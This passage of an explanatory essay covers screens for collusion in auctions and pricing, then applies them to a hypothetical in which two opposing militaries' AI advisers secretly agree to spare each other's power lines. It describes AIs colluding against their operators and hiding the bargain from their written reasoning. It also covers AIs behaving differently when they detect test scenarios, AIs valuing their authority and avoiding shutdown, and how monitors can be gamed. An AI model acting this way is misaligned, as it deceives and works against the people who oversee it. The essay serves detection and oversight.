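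*Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes a related test. When every bid exceeded the government's secret maximum price, the firms bid again. The lowest bidder in the first round was also lowest in the second more than 95% of the time, even when the two lowest bids in the first round had almost tied. The second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time, as expected after a close contest. The firms had probably chosen the winner in advance.

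### Gains passed up

Both of these screens compare many bids or sellers, but *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that needs data from only one seller. The audit checks whether the seller's pricing algorithm passed up profitable alternatives.

The audit measures regret, the extra profit that a seller could have made in hindsight. For each price *p* that the seller charged, the auditor takes all the periods with that price and finds the single replacement price *p*′ that would have earned the most in them. If *π*ₜ(*p*) is the profit from price *p* in period *t*, the average regret over *T* periods is

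(1/*T*) × Σₚ max over *p*′ of Σ [*π*ₜ(*p*′) − *π*ₜ(*p*)],

where the inner sum covers the periods in which the seller charged *p*.

The power-line game shows why a cartel member has high regret. If both AIs spare the lines, North's AI earns 3 points a day but would have earned 5 if it had struck and South's moves had stayed the same, so its regret is 2 points a day. If both strike, neither would have earned more by sparing the lines, so neither has any regret. The calculation deliberately ignores retaliation, because fear of retaliation makes a cartel member pass up the gain.

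A seller that always charges $1.90 has no data on what it would have earned at $1.80. To pass the audit, its algorithm must sometimes try other prices at random and record how likely it was to choose each. If it tries a price one time in twenty, the auditor can estimate that price's average profit by giving each result twenty times its normal weight. A seller with low regret and good enough records passes with high probability, but one with poor records can fail even if it did nothing wrong.

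A follow-up, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), relaxes the requirement that every price have some chance of being chosen. Its experiments also show that an auditor who knows little about a seller's costs may miss inflated prices. In the standard simulated market, where a unit costs 1, the monopoly price is about 1.92, but that would be the competitive price if a unit cost 1.53. An auditor who cannot rule out the higher cost cannot tell whether a price of 1.92 is competitive or inflated.

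### How many alarms are true

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose 1% of pairs of AIs collude, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of honest pairs. Among 10,000 pairs, the test catches 90 of the 100 that collude and flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct.

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common collusion is. If 10% of pairs colluded, two-thirds of the alarms would be true. North has only one pair to judge and no reliable figure for how often such AIs collude, so it has to guess a starting probability.

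A second test on new data helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Of the 585 flagged pairs, it would again flag 81 guilty ones and about 25 honest ones, so about 77% of the pairs flagged twice would be guilty. But an honest AI may avoid the power lines for a lasting reason, such as strong air defences, and that would set off both tests.

In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) screened just over 4,000 Japanese construction firms for signs of collusion. Their first test flagged about 15% of the firms. About 5% of competitive firms would have been flagged by chance, so up to a third of the flagged firms could have been competing honestly. The researchers then kept only the 240 clearest cases, and they estimate that 2% or fewer of these were false alarms.

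North doesn't need to be certain of collusion before it takes a precaution that does little harm. With 15% of alarms true, a response is worthwhile if the loss it prevents when there is a cartel is at least 6.5 times the loss it causes each time it is used. Having officers choose more of the targets might meet that standard, but switching off the AI in the middle of a battle might not. Chassang and Kawai similarly suggest that buyers who suspect collusion but cannot prove it should change the auction. When Japan's infrastructure ministry began scoring the quality of proposals as well as their price, prices fell. The scores were unpredictable, so a cartel could no longer be sure that its chosen firm would win.

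### Applying the screens to a war

Collusion is harder to detect in a war than in the construction auctions, which had a clear measure of success and tens of thousands of repetitions. War has no equivalent of a competitive price to compare moves against. Nobody knows how often an honest AI would propose striking South's power lines, and the right frequency changes as the front moves. A six-week war with one strike a night also provides only 42 strikes to examine.

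If an honest AI would choose the power lines one night in twenty, it would still leave them alone for all 42 nights about 12% of the time. North would need about 90 nights without a strike on the lines for that chance to fall to 1%.

Searching for any suspicious gap makes the problem worse. If an honest AI chose at random among 20 kinds of target, about two kinds would still be untouched after six weeks, so an analyst who searched the record for an untouched kind would usually find one. North should therefore decide which targets it suspects the AI of sparing before it looks at the record, or use one part of the record to form a suspicion and another to test it.

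An AI may also spare a target for an innocent reason, such as judging that the aircraft would not return. Its intentions are hidden, and an AI in a cartel could give the same reason.

### What North can test alone

North could give the same nightly reports to human planners or to several dissimilar AIs and ask which targets they would choose. Suppose the planners propose the power lines on ten of the 42 nights and North's AI never does. If both were equally inclined to propose them, the chance that all ten proposals would come from the planners would be about 1 in 1,900. That would be strong evidence that the AI and the planners judge targets differently, but the reason might be that the AI judges them better.

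Officers could go further with a regret audit, which estimates what North lost. They would compare how much each strike helped with the likely effect of striking the power lines instead. They would have to judge both by North's own goals, because they don't know what the AI privately values. The officers' random strikes would supply some of the missing data, just as a seller's random prices do. But a few strikes would give only a rough estimate, and their effects might take weeks to appear.

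North could also run a copy of its AI on invented reports. In one version, South has just bombed North's power lines, and in the other, South has bombed a depot of equal value. If the AI proposes striking South's power lines only in the first version, it may be enforcing a bargain, or it may believe in retaliating in kind, as many human commanders do. North can run this test hundreds of times, which partly makes up for the small number of moves in a short war, but the AI can behave differently if it recognises that a report is invented.

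North can also see some of South's strikes. It knows whether its own power lines have been hit, so it can see that both sides are sparing power lines. If each AI had a 12% chance of leaving the lines alone for six weeks, both would do so by chance only 1.3% of the time. But this assumes the two choices are independent, and both AIs may have decided, for the same honest reason, that power lines are poor targets.

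North would need South's records to learn whether South's AI never proposed the strikes or South's officers rejected them, and how the AI explained its choices. A market regulator can demand such records from every firm, but enemies are unlikely to exchange them during a war because the records would reveal their intelligence sources and future targets.

North could not trust South's records anyway. South could forge a log that made North's AI look guilty, hoping that North would switch off a good adviser. Cryptographic methods let two parties compute a joint result without sharing their data, but they cannot prove that the data were genuine. The two sides might compare records after the war, as historians did with the secret air war over Korea, but the cartel would already have caused harm by then.

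### Accurate reasoning and collusive prices

North does have its own AI's written reasoning, which might reveal a bargain that the moves do not. Lee and Park's *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) tested how well such reasoning reveals collusion in nine language models. Copies of each model set prices for 300 rounds in two-seller markets, and eight of the models also played in three-seller markets.

The researchers checked in two ways whether the sellers' reasoning matched their behavior. In the two-seller markets, they had another model list the causes and effects that each seller mentioned, such as a rival's price affecting the seller's own, and then used statistical tests to look for the same relationships in what the sellers did. They also classified the wording of each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral, and compared the mix with how often the seller priced below, above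 or near its rival's last price.

The table gives results for six of the models in two-seller markets. A collusion score of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. Accuracy and the intent gap both measure how closely reasoning matched behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher accuracy or a lower intent gap means a closer match.

| Model | Collusion | Accuracy of stated causes | Intent gap |
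|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what drove its prices, yet it earned well above the competitive level. The same was true with three sellers, although its collusion score fell to 0.27. Across all nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between collusion and accuracy. Nine models with six to ten runs each are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but GPT-5 alone shows that accurate reasoning and collusive pricing can occur together.

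Lee and Park conclude that reading a model's reasoning cannot be the only safeguard, and recommend auditing prices and testing models on hypothetical moves by their rivals. The reasoning can still be useful. When the two Claude models priced cooperatively, the cooperation was usually explicit in their reasoning, and an auditor looking for it could have noticed. But an auditor who checked only whether the reasoning was accurate would have had little cause to suspect GPT-5.

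The pricing agents also had no reason to hide anything, since their job was to make money. An AI betraying North would have a strong reason to keep the bargain out of its written reasoning. North should therefore treat an open reference to a bargain as serious evidence of collusion, but finding no such reference is only weak evidence that there is no bargain.

### When the cartel knows the test

Firms that know how a screen works may be deterred from colluding, or they may only learn what to hide. To find out which happens, Kawai and Nakabayashi wrote to 107 of their 240 suspect firms in February 2019. Each letter explained the screen and included the firm's own results. The other 133 firms received no letter.

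The test used contracts that went to the firm with the highest ratio of quality to price. When two scores almost tie, luck should decide the winner, so narrow winners and narrow losers should bid the same price on average. Before the letters, among the firms the test had flagged, narrow losers bid about 2% more than narrow winners. Among firms that received a letter, the difference then fell to 0.3%, which could be chance. Among those that did not, it fell only from 1.9% to 1.4%.

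Yet the firms that received letters do not seem to have stopped colluding. Their bids did not fall significantly and their proposals did not improve. Losing firms more often bid above the secret maximum price, where they had no chance of winning. This hid one sign of collusion but created another, which a second screen could look for. NASDAQ dealers, by contrast, changed their quotes and narrowed their spreads within days of newspaper reports about the missing odd eighths. Publicity may explain the difference, since nobody outside the experiment knew about the letters.

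A badly designed screen can even strengthen a cartel. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a regulator that penalises every firm in a market if the winning price suddenly changes. Without the regulator, the firms are too impatient to collude, because each would rather undercut the others today than share high prices later. With the regulator, undercutting starts a price war, which triggers a large penalty for every firm, including the one that undercut. Every firm therefore keeps its price high.

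North would make the same mistake if it replaced its AI whenever the AI's choice of targets changed abruptly. An AI in the cartel would then risk replacement if it left and started striking the power lines, so it would have a reason to stay.

Ortner and colleagues recommend tests that a firm will almost certainly pass if it competes, whatever the other firms do. A cartel cannot use such a test to threaten a member that leaves. The test for missing close bids meets this standard. Firms may still find ways to pass while colluding, so passing does not prove that they are honest. But in one example with two firms, avoiding suspicious bids reduces the cartel's profit so much that, for some levels of patience, the firms can no longer sustain collusion.

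The AIs in this example care about keeping their authority and not being switched off, so losing either might be the equivalent of a fine. A threat to replace an AI that fails a test could therefore deter it. North could announce that it runs screens without revealing which ones, but an AI trained on published research would already know many.

A test is safer if it is hard to beat even when the AI knows about it. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and Taylor list this among the features of a good screen in slides on their price screen. If North counted strikes on South's power lines, North's AI could pass by proposing a few strikes that did no lasting damage. If North instead measured how long South's computing centre went without power, the AI could pass only by causing the harm the bargain was meant to prevent. The two AIs could then agree to spare something else, so North would have to measure several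 things they might want to protect.
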